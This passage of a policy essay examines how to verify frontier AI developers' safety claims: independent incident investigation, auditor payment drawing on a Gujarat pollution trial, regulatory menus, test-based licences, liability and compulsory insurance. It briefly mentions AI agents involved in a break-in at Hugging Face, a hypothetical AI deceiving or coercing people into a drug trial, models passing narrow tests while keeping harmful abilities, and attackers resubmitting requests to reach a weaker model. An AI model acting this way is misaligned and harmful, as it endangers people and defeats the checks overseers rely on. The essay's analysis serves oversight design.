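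The investigation was much narrower than an audit. Greenblatt's (2026) short summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, explains that the agreement with OpenAI limited the investigation to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. It excluded three subjects an auditor would want to examine: the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security compromise, and the quality of the company's own investigation and planned fixes. Nearly all the data came from one week in July, although agents had used similar message boards in training since May.

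OpenAI could also redact any non-public information beyond the scope and terms of the work. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. This is reassuring about the week they studied, but it doesn't cover the subjects they weren't allowed to investigate.

The investigators took no payment from OpenAI, which removed the most obvious conflict of interest, but others can remain. Brundage and colleagues note that assessors depend on developers' goodwill for access to future models, and so may feel pressure to avoid awkward findings. There is no sign that this happened here, since the findings embarrassed OpenAI, but a developer that dislikes a report can choose not to invite the investigators back.

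A comment on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* criticised OpenAI's restrictive terms and called for the kind of access the National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash. METR's proposal is milder. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers conducting or at least reviewing the investigations. A legal right of access after serious incidents would be better, because a developer is least likely to invite outsiders when it has the most to hide.

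### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to pay auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, heavily polluting plants there have had to hire private auditors, who visit three times a year, measure pollution and report to the state regulator. On paper, the system included sensible safeguards. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed false reports.

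*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that the pollution audit system barely worked. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000 rupees, but plants paid an average of about 24,000 for an audit, so many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year trial with 473 plants. They randomly chose about half to enter a new system, and left the rest as they were. The new system had four parts:

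- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund, rather than the plant, paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about these back-checks but not which readings they would cover.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

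The researchers also measured honesty under the old system by arranging unannounced back-checks at some of the plants that had kept it. For one air pollutant, auditors there reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit, but the back-checks showed that 59% did. Auditors reported 73% of plants as just below the limit (between 75% and 100% of it), compared with 19% in the back-checks. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

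The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, so better auditors joining the scheme can't explain the drop. The firms' honesty depended on who hired and paid them and whether anyone checked their work.

An independent survey about six months after the last audits found that plants in the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The drop was mainly in water pollution. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and it shrank to about 0.11 when the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings.

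The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, and nearly all the improvement came from the worst polluters. Duflo and colleagues argue convincingly that honest audits changed behaviour where the regulator was likely to act on them. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of its actions against plants at over ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of those against plants slightly above it.

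The trial tested the four changes as a package, so nobody can say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which is some evidence for that change on its own, but the researchers didn't randomise it. The trial also lasted only two years, and back-checkers might start to collude with auditors over a longer period. Even so, this is a rare example of a randomised trial of an oversight system that measured the effect on the harm itself.

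### When rating agencies compete

Credit ratings are a warning about letting more auditors compete. A company that sells bonds usually pays an agency to rate how likely it is to repay them. Moody's and S&P dominated this business until a third agency, Fitch, became a serious rival.

Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, found that as Fitch grew, the older rating agencies' ratings went up, followed the bond market's pricing of risk less closely, and became worse at predicting default. The study wasn't an experiment, so something else may have contributed. But the results are what one would expect if bond issuers can take their business to whichever agency rates them most favorably.

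Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* quotes an account of how clients in some sectors hired the rating agency that required the smallest cushion against losses for its top rating, so agencies that insisted on a larger cushion lost the business.

Two other studies, cited by Duflo and colleagues, suggest that payment by the rated company is part of the problem. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency appeared to have more business at stake. Griffin and Tang found that within a single agency, the team that monitored existing ratings of complex debt was more accurate than the business-oriented team that issued them.

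A larger supply of AI auditors won't make audits honest if developers choose their own auditors, and it might make audits worse. Licensed private verifiers face the same problem because they would also compete for developers' business.

### A market with about five clients

The market for AI audits is far smaller than Gujarat's, with roughly five frontier labs as clients. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide specialise in assessing frontier AI safety, including 21 to 50 at METR and 15 to 20 at Apollo Research, which focuses on deceptive behaviour by models. The shortage already affects regulation, because the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to undergo independent evaluation only as far as they can find qualified assessors.

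In a market this small, each client has more power over its auditor. A firm with two frontier clients could lose half its frontier income by upsetting one. But everyone would also know who had approved a model that later caused a disaster. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation matters more in concentrated markets, but note that in recent American history it hasn't been enough to keep reporting reliable without regulatory oversight.

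Assigning auditors would still help, mainly because the developer could no longer choose a lenient one or dismiss a strict one. Randomness matters less when only two or three firms can do the work. Auditors also need time to learn how a frontier developer operates, so reassigning them every year would be wasteful. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases, and three years might be reasonable. Since many assessors specialise in one kind of risk, the assigned auditor would often have to be a team from several organisations.

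Central payment is the easiest feature to apply to AI audits. From January 2027, Illinois will charge large frontier developers a share of the cost of administering its Act, and it could collect money for audits in much the same way. If each audit cost $5 million, five a year would cost $25 million, and the fee would be at most 1% of any covered developer's revenue.

Back-checks, in which a second team repeats an auditor's measurements, are harder to use for AI. In Gujarat, the second team could measure the same pollutant at the same outlet a few days later. Some claims by AI developers can be checked in a similar way. A second team can rerun a test on a saved copy of the model, or try to download the weights from an employee's account. But two competent teams may honestly disagree about whether a safeguard is good enough, and paying auditors for accuracy on such judgments would mostly reward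 them for guessing what the second team will think. Auditors' pay should therefore depend only on claims that someone can check.

Brundage and colleagues propose several ways to protect auditors' independence. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships, work under standard terms that make it harder for companies to shop around, and wait before moving between auditing and industry. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors" would accredit firms and could withdraw accreditation. It would be modeled on the board that has overseen the auditors of American public companies since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. When Congress was considering that law, three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported compulsory rotation of auditors, but Congress didn't adopt it.

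Brundage and colleagues list several alternative sources of payment for auditors, including insurers, a fund run by a regulator, business customers and an industry-wide levy. They find payment by insurers or regulators especially promising, but recommend only more research for now because there is little evidence. That is too cautious, because the Gujarat trial is good evidence for central payment combined with assignment and back-checks, and a pilot with five developers would be cheap. The main danger is that lobbying would shift to whoever assigns the auditors.

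### What the first audits could settle

The first Illinois audits should show whether the problems found in Gujarat also exist at AI companies, but only if someone checks the auditors. Five clean reports in 2028 would prove very little. If each developer has a 30% chance of a serious deviation from its framework, even perfectly honest and competent auditors would have about a 17% chance of finding nothing wrong at any of the five.

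Rechecking individual claims would be more informative. If each of five audits covered 100 checkable claims, a second team could recheck a random 20 from each, or 100 in total. It would find about 29 false passes if the auditors were as unreliable as those under Gujarat's old system, and about five if they were as reliable as those under the new one. These rechecks would distinguish a badly corrupted system from a fairly honest one within a year, though a result in between would be hard to interpret because claims from the same developer aren't fully independent.

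The Act doesn't provide for such rechecks, and Illinois has until January 2028 to fix this. Developers must keep the unredacted report for as long as a model is in use plus five years, but the Act doesn't expressly require anyone to keep the saved models, logs and working papers that a second team would need.

To learn whether it matters who chooses the auditor, the state could assign auditors to two or three developers, let the others choose their own, and compare how often each group of auditors passes false claims. It should also track which auditors lose clients after a critical report. The comparison would be crude with so few companies, but if the auditors chosen by developers passed many more false claims than the assigned ones, letting developers choose would be hard to defend.

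It will take longer to find out whether audits make developers more careful. The best early sign would be a developer delaying a release or fixing a safeguard because of an auditor's finding, even though doing so puts it at a disadvantage. If the reports are accurate but developers change nothing, as most plants in Gujarat changed little when penalties were unlikely, the state will need stronger penalties more than better auditors.

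## Regulatory menus and contracts that make developers reveal risk

Regulators and auditors examine developers to find out how risky they are, but both are short of people who can do this. A regulator can also learn about risk by offering developers a choice and seeing what they pick, which economists call screening. Car insurers have long done this. A driver who agrees to pay the first $2,000 of any repair in return for a lower premium probably expects few accidents, and the insurer learns this without watching the driver.

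The case for screening AI developers is that a developer can usually estimate its own risk better than an outsider can. A single rule leaves that estimate unused, because careful and careless developers go through the same review. A menu of regulatory options can use it if one option is a light burden for a safe developer and a heavy one for a risky developer. Developers then sort themselves by the option they choose, and the regulator's few experts can concentrate on the ones that need attention.

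### A two-track example

Suppose a regulator lets each developer choose how to release a new model. On the slow track, officials review the model first and make the developer fix what they find. The delay costs the developer $50 million, but the developer owes no special penalty afterwards. On the fast track, the developer releases the model at once and owes a penalty, F, if the model causes a serious incident. A safe developer's model has a 1% chance of causing one, and a risky developer's has a 5% chance. Each developer knows its own risk, but the regulator knows only that both kinds exist.

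The expected cost of the fast track is the developer's risk multiplied by the penalty, F. This cost is below $50 million for the safe developer if F is less than $5 billion, and above $50 million for the risky one if F is more than $1 billion. Any penalty between $1 billion and $5 billion therefore separates them.

| Penalty F | Safe developer expects to pay | Risky developer expects to pay | What they choose |
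| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $0.5 billion | $5 million | $25 million | Both take the fast track |
| $2 billion | $20 million | $100 million | Safe one fast, risky one slow |
| $6 billion | $60 million | $300 million | Both take the slow track |

With a $2 billion penalty, any developer whose risk is above 2.5% (the $50 million cost of delay divided by the penalty) would choose the review. The regulator has to estimate roughly what a delay costs and choose a cutoff, but it doesn't have to measure any developer's risk.

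Separation fails if the risky developer can pay only $0.8 billion. It then expects to lose at most $40 million on the fast track, however large F is, so it skips the review. Compulsory insurance or a quicker review might fix this. If neither developer can pay more than $0.8 billion, the safe one expects to lose $8 million on the fast track and the risky one $40 million, so a review that cost $25 million would separate them again.

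### The revelation principle

A menu is a simple mechanism in which the developer's choice is the message and the posted terms set the outcome of each choice. It has to meet two conditions. Participation means that no developer does worse by taking part than by staying out of the market. Incentive compatibility here means that each kind of developer does best with the option meant for it. Participation matters even when a government makes the scheme compulsory, because a developer can still cancel a release or launch it in another country.

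The central result about such schemes is the revelation principle, which holds that a regulator could achieve whatever a mechanism achieves by asking developers directly about their risk and applying a rule under which the truth is their best answer. In the example, the regulator could drop the menu, ask each developer whether its risk is 1% or 5%, and put the 1% developers on the fast track and the 5% developers under review. A risky developer would gain nothing by lying, because it would get the fast track, which it had already turned down when choosing from the menu.

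In symbols, let θ be the developer's type (here its risk), let h be the rule that turns a message m into an outcome h(m), and let u(x, θ) be what outcome x is worth to type θ. Suppose that type θ does best in the original mechanism by sending the message m\*(θ). Then

u(h(m\*(θ)), θ) ≥ u(h(m), θ) for every message m.

Now let the regulator ask for the type and send the matching message on the developer's behalf. This gives a new rule, g(θ′) = h(m\*(θ′)), for each reported type θ′. Because m\*(θ′) is one of the messages that the first line covers,

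u(g(θ), θ) ≥ u(g(θ′), θ) for every report θ′.

A menu is incentive compatible if each developer does at least as well with the option meant for its type θ as with any other option. The participation condition is u(g(θ), θ) ≥ u₀, where u₀ is the payoff from staying out. If a release is worth V to the developer, the two tracks are worth V − $50 million and V − θF. Incentive compatibility then requires 0.01F ≤ $50 million ≤ 0.05F, so that a developer with θ = 0.01 does at least as well on the second track and one with θ = 0.05 does at least as well on the first.

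The revelation principle is most useful for showing that a regulator's aim can't be achieved. If the regulator can't achieve it by asking developers directly, under rules that make honesty their best response, then no auction or negotiation will achieve it either. The principle also holds when developers take hidden actions and when a mechanism has several stages. But the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences warns that one mechanism can have several equilibria, so the participants might settle on a worse one than the designer intended.

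In the 1980s, economists applied these tools to the regulation of monopolies such as utilities. Baron and Myerson (1982), in *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs*, derived prices and subsidies based on the firm's own report of its costs, set so that the firm never makes a loss and never gains by lying. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole added hidden effort in 1986 (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, *Jean Tirole*, 2014). In their model, the regulator sees the firm's final cost but can't tell how much of it reflects cheap technology and how much reflects hard work, so the contract must also make effort worthwhile for the firm.

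An AI regulator can't observe effort directly either, but the two-track menu partly rewards it. With a $2 billion penalty, a developer on the fast track saves $2 million in expected penalties for every tenth of a percentage point it takes off its risk. A developer on the slow track saves nothing by reducing its risk, so a real scheme should probably include a smaller penalty on that track too.

Two later results suggest that an AI regulator may not be able to achieve all that the theory describes. In *Regulating a monopolist with uncertain costs without transfers*, Amador and Bagwell (2022) studied a regulator that can't pay or charge the firm, and found conditions under which the best policy is a simple price cap. An AI agency that can't set fees or penalties may likewise end up with one limit for all developers, although it could still vary how long a review takes. The standard theory also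 assumes that the regulator can assign a probability to each type of firm, and nobody has credible probabilities for frontier AI. Guo and Shmaya (2025) do without them and look for a policy that works fairly well in all circumstances, which seems the better starting point for AI regulation.

### Fryer's menu

In the *Wall Street Journal* in March 2026, Fryer proposed a regulatory menu for AI developers. He treats AI as one case of a problem of hidden information that also arises with hospitals and police departments.

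The blogger aritang summarises the remedy as two tracks. Track A offers lighter compliance in exchange for full transparency to a certified auditor. Track B requires no transparency but imposes strict liability, so the developer pays for harm whether or not it was at fault, with penalties that match the cost to society. A risky firm should choose Track B, for fear that the auditor would catch it if it tried to pass as safe on Track A.

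Whether the menu separates risky developers from safe ones depends heavily on the auditor. Suppose an incident costs society $10 billion and opening its books on Track A costs a developer $30 million. On Track B, a developer with a 1% risk expects to pay $100 million and one with a 5% risk expects to pay $500 million. The risky developer will therefore prefer Track A unless its expected fine there exceeds $470 million. A fine of about $590 million is enough if the auditor catches it 80% of the time, but the fine has to exceed $2.35 billion if the auditor catches it only 20% of the time. With auditors as lenient as Gujarat's were before the reform, risky developers would choose Track A and get its lighter rules.

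Track B also suits the riskiest frontier developers poorly, because it leaves them unexamined and relies on payment after the harm. That may be fine for hiring software, where individual harms are fairly small and most firms can pay for them. For models that could help cause a catastrophe, the menu should instead lead risky developers to choose review, as in the two-track example.

### Licences as bets on evidence

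A regulator can also tie a developer's payoff to test results instead of waiting for an incident. An ordinary pass mark isn't enough to deter developers with non-compliant models. Suppose applying costs $10 million, approval is worth $1 billion, and the test wrongly passes 5% of non-compliant models. A developer with a non-compliant model gets an expected $50 million, more than the cost of applying, so it applies, and one in twenty such developers gets through. To deter them, the regulator has to keep the chance of a false pass at or below the cost of applying divided by the value of approval, which is 1% here.

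Singh and colleagues build this calculation into the licence. They describe a provider by its evidence distribution, P, meaning the probability of each possible test result. The provider pays a fee C and picks a licence π, which lets it earn up to π(z) if the test result is z, and never more than a market cap R. The menu of licences should have two properties:

- **Obedience:** for every non-compliant P, the expected value of every licence is at most C, so the provider can't expect to recover its fee.
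- **Feasibility:** for every compliant P, at least one licence has an expected value above C, so the provider has a reason to enter.

One version works like a series of bets. The licence starts at the value of the fee, and after each test it is multiplied by 1 + λ(score − τ), where τ is the required average score and λ is a stake that the provider chooses. With a fee of $10 million, a required pass rate of 90% and a stake of 0.5, each pass raises the licence's value by 5% and each failure cuts it by 45%. A provider with a true pass rate of 90% expects to break even. If the true rate is 95%, the licence's expected value grows by 2.5% per test, reaching about $118 million after 100 tests if the cap allows it. If the true rate is 80%, the expected value after 100 tests is about $60,000.

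By the main theorem, a menu with both properties exists if and only if the evidence distributions that break the rule form a closed and convex set (a credal set). Closed means that the set includes its boundary, so a provider exactly at the limit fails. Convex means that any random blend of two non-compliant distributions is also non-compliant.

To see why the non-compliant set must be convex, suppose no licence is worth more than C to a provider using model A or to one using model B. A provider that picks A or B at random for each request gets the average of the two values, which is also at most C. Any menu that deters A and B therefore deters every blend of them, including any blend that the rule counts as compliant and the menu should not exclude. Conversely, if the non-compliant set is closed and convex, a flat boundary can separate it from any compliant provider, and the regulator can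 use that boundary to design a licence that is profitable only for providers on the compliant side.

### Why a checklist can fail

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model must refuse more than 85% of test requests for help with biological weapons and more than 85% of those for help with cyberattacks.

| | Refuses biological requests | Refuses cyber requests | Meets both requirements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
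| Model A | 99% | 79% | No |
| Model B | 79% | 99% | No |
| Each request goes to A or B at random | 89% | 89% | Yes |

The provider passes even though neither of its models is acceptable, and more testing of the same kind would only confirm the 89% figures. The blend could be worse than one model that refuses 89% of each. If each model always responds the same way to a given request, an attacker can resubmit the request until it reaches the weaker model, and up to 22% of requests would eventually succeed instead of 11%.

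This happens because the rule requires providers to meet both requirements. Each requirement alone produces a convex set of failing models, but a provider that fails either one is non-compliant, and the union of two convex sets is usually not convex. Real safety rules nearly always have several requirements, so this is a serious problem for overseeing frontier AI through payoffs alone.

Singh and colleagues suggest two ways around this problem. The regulator can also ban every blend of failing models, which in this example means requiring an average refusal rate above 92.5%. That rule is safe, but it excludes an honest developer whose model refuses 90% of both biological and cyber requests. Alternatively, the regulator can replace the checklist with a weighted average and a lower threshold. At 90%, models A and B and their blends all fail, but a model that refuses every biological request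 and only 81% of cyber requests passes. I would not want a regulator to let a high refusal rate for one weapon offset a low rate for another, so the stricter ban looks better for catastrophic risks.

The experiments are small. In the first, the regulator banned three distributions over three possible results: (0.35, 0.35, 0.30), (0.35, 0.30, 0.35) and (0.30, 0.35, 0.35). A provider mixed them equally, so that each result came up a third of the time. The provider got a licence when the regulator checked the mixture against each banned distribution separately. When the regulator also banned mixtures of the three, the provider got no licence and stayed out.

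The second experiment used photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In training, 95% of the waterbirds appeared on water, so a model could do well by looking at the background. The fee was 15 and the cap was 250. After 300 samples to set a baseline, the licence of a model trained to handle unusual backgrounds grew to the cap, while that of an ordinary model never recovered the fee. The first model's advantage came from hard pictures, such as waterbirds on land. But the regulator had built its banned set from the same kind of ordinary model it was trying to detect, which made detection easier.

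The third experiment shows that an imperfect measure can deter providers who comply with the rule. The rule limited the gap between two groups' rates of favourable predictions to 0.6, but providers joined only if their gap was 0.45 or lower. Those with a gap of 0.5 stayed out because the statistic behind the licence overstates the gap. A true gap of 0.5 is measured as about 0.58 on average, which leaves little to gain from the bet.

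### Making developers compete on safety

Menus and licences deal with each developer separately. *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) instead proposes making developers compete. The regulator rejects any model below a minimum compliance score and pairs the rest at random. Both developers in a pair may release their models, but the one with the higher score also wins a premium, such as a tax credit or a faster review. This is an all-pay auction because the losers don't get back what they spent on compliance.

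With only a minimum score, each developer spends just enough to reach it. The premium makes it worth spending more. If a developer values the premium at v, and G(v) is the chance that a random rival values it less, the best extra spending is vG(v) minus the area under G from 0 to v. For example, if valuations are spread evenly between $0 and $100 million, a developer that values the premium at $60 million has a 60% chance of winning it. Its expected prize is therefore $36 million, and it spends an extra $18 million.

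In simulations, the auction raised participation by up to 15% and spending on compliance by up to 20%, compared with a minimum score alone. These figures follow from the model's assumptions, including that one score captures compliance and that a higher score always costs more. Bornstein and colleagues support the second assumption with an image classifier, for which raising the minority group's share of the training data from 5% to 50% cut a measure of unfairness from 22.6 to 9.4.

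A prize for beating rivals would give a developer that finds a better safeguard a reason to keep it secret, which matters more in AI than in most industries. A premium for reaching a second, higher score would avoid this problem, though the regulator would have to guess how high to set that score.

Tshilidzi Marwala's *Cutting the Cake of AI Governance* (United Nations University, 2026) offers a simpler scheme, based on the rule that one person cuts a cake and the other chooses a slice. The developer discloses its model's risks and proposes ways to test it, and the regulator picks the strictest test. Marwala argues that this makes honesty the developer's best choice, but it doesn't, at least in this form. Both people can see a cake, but only the developer knows which test its model would fail, and it can leave that test off the list. To prevent this, the regulator would need the power to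 add its own tests.

### Where the assumptions give way

A menu sorts developers by what they believe about their risk, and those beliefs may be wrong. Aritang points out that some companies, such as startups still learning about their own systems, don't know their own risk type. At a $2 billion penalty, a developer with a true risk of 5% that believes it is 2% expects to pay $40 million, which is less than the $50 million cost of a review, so it takes the fast track. The regulator can allow for some of this error by setting the penalty near the top of the workable range. At $4 billion, the same developer expects to pay $80 million and chooses review. A few safe developers that overestimate their risk will choose it too, but an unnecessary review costs far less than the billions a serious incident could cost.

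Singh and colleagues acknowledge that providers may also dislike risk, reason imperfectly or coordinate with one another. Reputation could also change the calculation, because choosing the slow track amounts to a public admission of high risk. In the $2 billion case, the risky developer gains only $50 million by choosing it, which is 1% of revenue for a company that earns $5 billion a year. If the admission would cost the developer more than that in lost business, it will take the fast track. Keeping the choice confidential would help, but the public would then know less about which developers are risky.

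The regulator also has to be able to observe outcomes. Penalties for incidents give developers a reason to hide them, and a risky developer that could conceal 60% of its incidents would expect to pay $40 million instead of $100 million. Test-based licences avoid this problem but depend on the quality of the test, and Singh and colleagues warn that developers can pass narrow tests while their models keep harmful abilities.

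Menus are even harder to design for rare catastrophes. If the two developers' risks were 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 2,000, only a penalty between $100 billion and $500 billion would separate them. Few companies could pay that, so a menu for catastrophic risk has to rely on tests and near misses.

The regulator must also keep its promises. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2014) describes a "ratchet effect" in regulation by short contracts. An efficient firm that works hard and earns large profits shows the regulator how much it can do, and the regulator may tighten the next contract. A firm that expects this holds back. The Academy advises using weaker incentives and learning about the firm gradually. AI developers would also worry about revealing that a strict safeguard is cheap. An annual review, like the one in the FRONTIER Act, keeps the rules current but makes long-term promises harder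 to believe.

Developers may doubt the threat as well as the promise. If they see only a 40% chance that the government would take $2 billion from a leading AI company, the risky developer again expects to pay $40 million and avoids review. A deposit held by a third party would make the threat more believable, but tying up the money would make the fast track more expensive.

Finally, someone has to enforce the contract. A licence that limits what a provider may charge does not constrain a developer that keeps a model for its own use and sells nothing, and most of the activity in the Hugging Face break-in came from a model that OpenAI had not released. A regulator would still need the legal power to find out about such a model and stop it. With that power, it could safely start with a small menu, such as a choice between a long review and a shorter one backed by a deposit. It could then audit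 a random few developers on each track to check whether they had sorted themselves as the theory predicts.

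## Liability and mandatory insurance

A regulator has to write a menu of options in advance and then honor it. Liability takes less preparation because the victim sues after the harm and a court makes the developer pay. A developer that expects this has a reason to prevent harm, and it can use everything it knows about its own models to do so.

### How liability encourages care

Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, sets out the standard model. A company spends x on care, which leaves a probability p(x) of an accident that does harm h. The best level of care for society minimises

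x + p(x)h.

Let x be a company's spending on care, p(x) the probability of an accident, and h the resulting harm in dollars. The expected cost to society is x + p(x)h. If the company has to pay for all the harm, this is also its own expected cost, so it chooses the level of care that is best for society. It spends on care until one more dollar reduces expected harm by exactly one dollar, which is when −p′(x)h = 1.

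Suppose an accident would do $10 billion of harm, and a developer can choose among four levels of care.

| Spending on care | Chance of an accident | Expected harm | Care plus expected harm | Care plus expected payment, if the developer has only $3 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $0 | 5% | $500 million | $500 million | $150 million |
| $50 million | 3% | $300 million | $350 million | $140 million |
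| $100 million | 2% | $200 million | $300 million | $160 million |
| $200 million | 1.5% | $150 million | $350 million | $245 million |

A developer that can pay the full $10 billion spends $100 million, because the second $50 million reduces expected harm by $100 million, but a further $100 million would reduce it by only $50 million.

The two main kinds of liability are strict liability and negligence. Under strict liability, which Fryer's Track B imposes, a developer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than the court requires. If the court requires $100 million of care, a developer that can pay damages in full takes that much care under either rule.

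But under negligence, a developer that meets the standard of care pays nothing for accidents, so it may release a model that isn't worth the risk. If a release is worth a total of $250 million, care costs $100 million, and expected harm is $200 million, the developer gains $150 million from a release whose total expected costs exceed its value by $50 million. Under strict liability, the developer would also have to pay for the harm, so it would hold the model back.

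Courts also need more information under negligence than under strict liability, where they need to know only what harm the developer caused. Under negligence, they must determine the right level of care and how much care the developer took. The standard leaves out precautions that outsiders can't observe, such as how hard the staff looked for a flaw.

### Developers that can't pay

A company that can't pay for the harm it causes is judgment-proof. If its assets are y, it minimises x + p(x)min(y, h), where min(y, h) is the smaller of its assets and the harm. In the last column of the table, a developer with $3 billion in assets spends only $50 million on care, because a second $50 million would cut its own expected payment by $30 million. Expected harm is $100 million higher as a result.

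*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that this problem is milder under negligence. In the example, the $3 billion developer would spend the full $100 million if that freed it from liability, because each cheaper option costs it at least $140 million. A developer with $1 billion still wouldn't, since taking no care costs it only $50 million. This result weakens the case for strict liability for AI, but negligence loses its advantage if courts can't recognise adequate care, and with frontier models they often won't be able to.

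A judgment-proof company also has little reason to buy insurance. If the $3 billion developer bought $10 billion of cover, 70% of the premium would pay for losses it would never have borne. The companies whose victims would benefit most from insurance are therefore the least likely to buy it, which is the main economic argument for making insurance compulsory.

However, compulsory insurance can make developers less careful. Shavell (2004), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, found that it tends to improve care when insurers can observe care and to weaken it when they can't. If the insurer can observe care, $10 billion of cover costs the developer $300 million at a 3% risk and $200 million at 2%, so the developer will spend another $50 million on safety to cut the risk from 3% to 2%. If the insurer can't, the premium is the same whatever the developer does,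 so a fully insured developer spends nothing on safety and the chance of an accident rises to 5%, compared with 3% without any insurance. A $3 billion deductible (the part of a loss the developer pays itself) would bring the risk back to 3%, but no lower. Insurers therefore need much the same access to a developer's records as auditors do.

### Charging for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, has developed the most detailed proposal for applying liability to AI. His *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* identifies two gaps in American law. First, victims usually have to prove negligence, which means naming a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the harm, and courts don't count the decision not to build a system as a precaution. Second, most of the expected harm comes from catastrophes that would bankrupt the developer or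 leave no court to hear the case.

His answer to the first gap is strict liability, which courts already apply to "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting with dynamite. Courts could treat training and deploying unpredictable AI systems as abnormally dangerous too, or legislatures could direct them to.

For the second gap, he proposes punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation. Developers would owe them after near misses, which are harms small enough to compensate that have the same causes as a possible catastrophe. Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives the example of an AI system that runs a drug trial and deceives or coerces people into taking part when it can't find enough volunteers. Some fall ill and sue. The system was clearly misaligned, and its developer couldn't have been confident beforehand that the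 harm would be so mild.

Each plaintiff's punitive damages, S, would be

S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A)

where:

- N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate, as a reasonable person would have estimated it when the developer trained or deployed the system.
- C_P is the plaintiff's own compensation, and C_T is the total compensable harm that the developer should have expected.
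- E_P measures how closely the plaintiff's injury is tied to the catastrophic risk. If precautions that halve the injury also halve the risk, E_P is 1. If they cut the risk by only 10%, it is 0.2.
- E_A is the average of this measure over all the compensable harms.

Suppose the system carried a 1-in-a-million chance of human extinction. If 8 billion lives are valued at $10 million each, N is $80 billion. If the expected compensable harm was $20 million and one patient's injuries came to $2 million, that patient would receive $8 billion in punitive damages if E_P was average, and $4 billion if it was half the average. A developer couldn't reduce the total much by suppressing the symptoms, because the total depends on N. It would have to reduce the catastrophic risk itself or prevent every compensable harm.

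The second possibility is a weakness, because a developer might learn to prevent the warnings without preventing the catastrophe. Weil accepts that his framework wouldn't work well if developers expect few near misses. Rarer near misses also require larger damages. If the system had only a 10% chance of causing a near miss before a catastrophe, damages for the near miss would have to total $800 billion for the developer to expect to pay $80 billion. Weil suggests estimating C_T from the harm the system did, but this would leave out the tenfold increase. If the increase were included, few if any developers could pay, so the judgment-proof problem would return.

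The law is another obstacle, because punitive damages currently require malice or recklessness, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on harm that never happened. He thinks legislation is the more likely route. Even a statute might not be enough, because the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards far above nine times the compensation would be constitutional, and $8 billion is 4,000 times $2 million. The Court has sometimes counted potential harm as well, but never on this scale.

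Critics also doubt that a jury could estimate N. Weil replies, in a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), that every programme to reduce AI risk depends at least implicitly on such an estimate. That is true, but a regulator deciding whether to require a test can use a rough estimate, whereas a tenfold error in N produces a tenfold error in the damages under Weil's formula.

### Insurers as verifiers

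*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, July 2026) argues that developers should be required to carry liability insurance and that insurers should do most of the safety verification. Weil objects to private verifiers that developers choose and pay, because these verifiers lose business by being strict and lose little by being wrong. An insurer, by contrast, has to pay the claims if it underestimates a developer's risk.

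Suppose a law requires $10 billion of cover. The insurer's work would then go roughly as follows:

1. It assesses the developer, using the computing power behind its models, the results of capability and safety tests, and how widely it deploys them. The insurer can hire specialists or pay an outside evaluator, who then answers to the insurer rather than the developer.
2. It sets a price. If it is confident that the chance of a $10 billion loss is 2%, the premium is $200 million plus costs and profit. If the evidence shows only that the chance is between 2% and 4%, the insurer might charge nearly $400 million. The developer can then save almost $200 million by letting evaluators see more.
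3. It sets conditions, such as a deductible, better isolation of test systems or tighter security for the weights.
4. It monitors the developer while the policy runs, and can make continued cover depend on fixing a problem.
5. After an accident, it investigates and pays.
6. It underwrites the developer again each year, and sooner if the developer starts a new frontier training run, releases a model's weights or finds abilities beyond those the insurer assessed.

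Commercial insurers often refuse to pay when a client has broken the policy's conditions. That encourages care but leaves victims with nothing. A compulsory policy should make the insurer pay the victims anyway and then recover the money from the developer.

Under this plan, the government sets the minimum cover and checks that insurers can pay. An official choosing between a $10 billion minimum and a $50 billion one needs some idea of how much damage a model could do, so Weil is only partly right to argue that neither task requires officials to judge which models are safe.

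Insurers also have no reason to charge for damage beyond the cover they sell. One that has sold $10 billion of cover loses the same amount whether an accident costs $10 billion or $1 trillion. Weil accepts this, and would require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, make them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight for extreme risks. He expects the insurance to reduce extreme risks too, since many precautions, such as containing models during tests, prevent both small and large accidents.

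### Electrical fires and nuclear reactors

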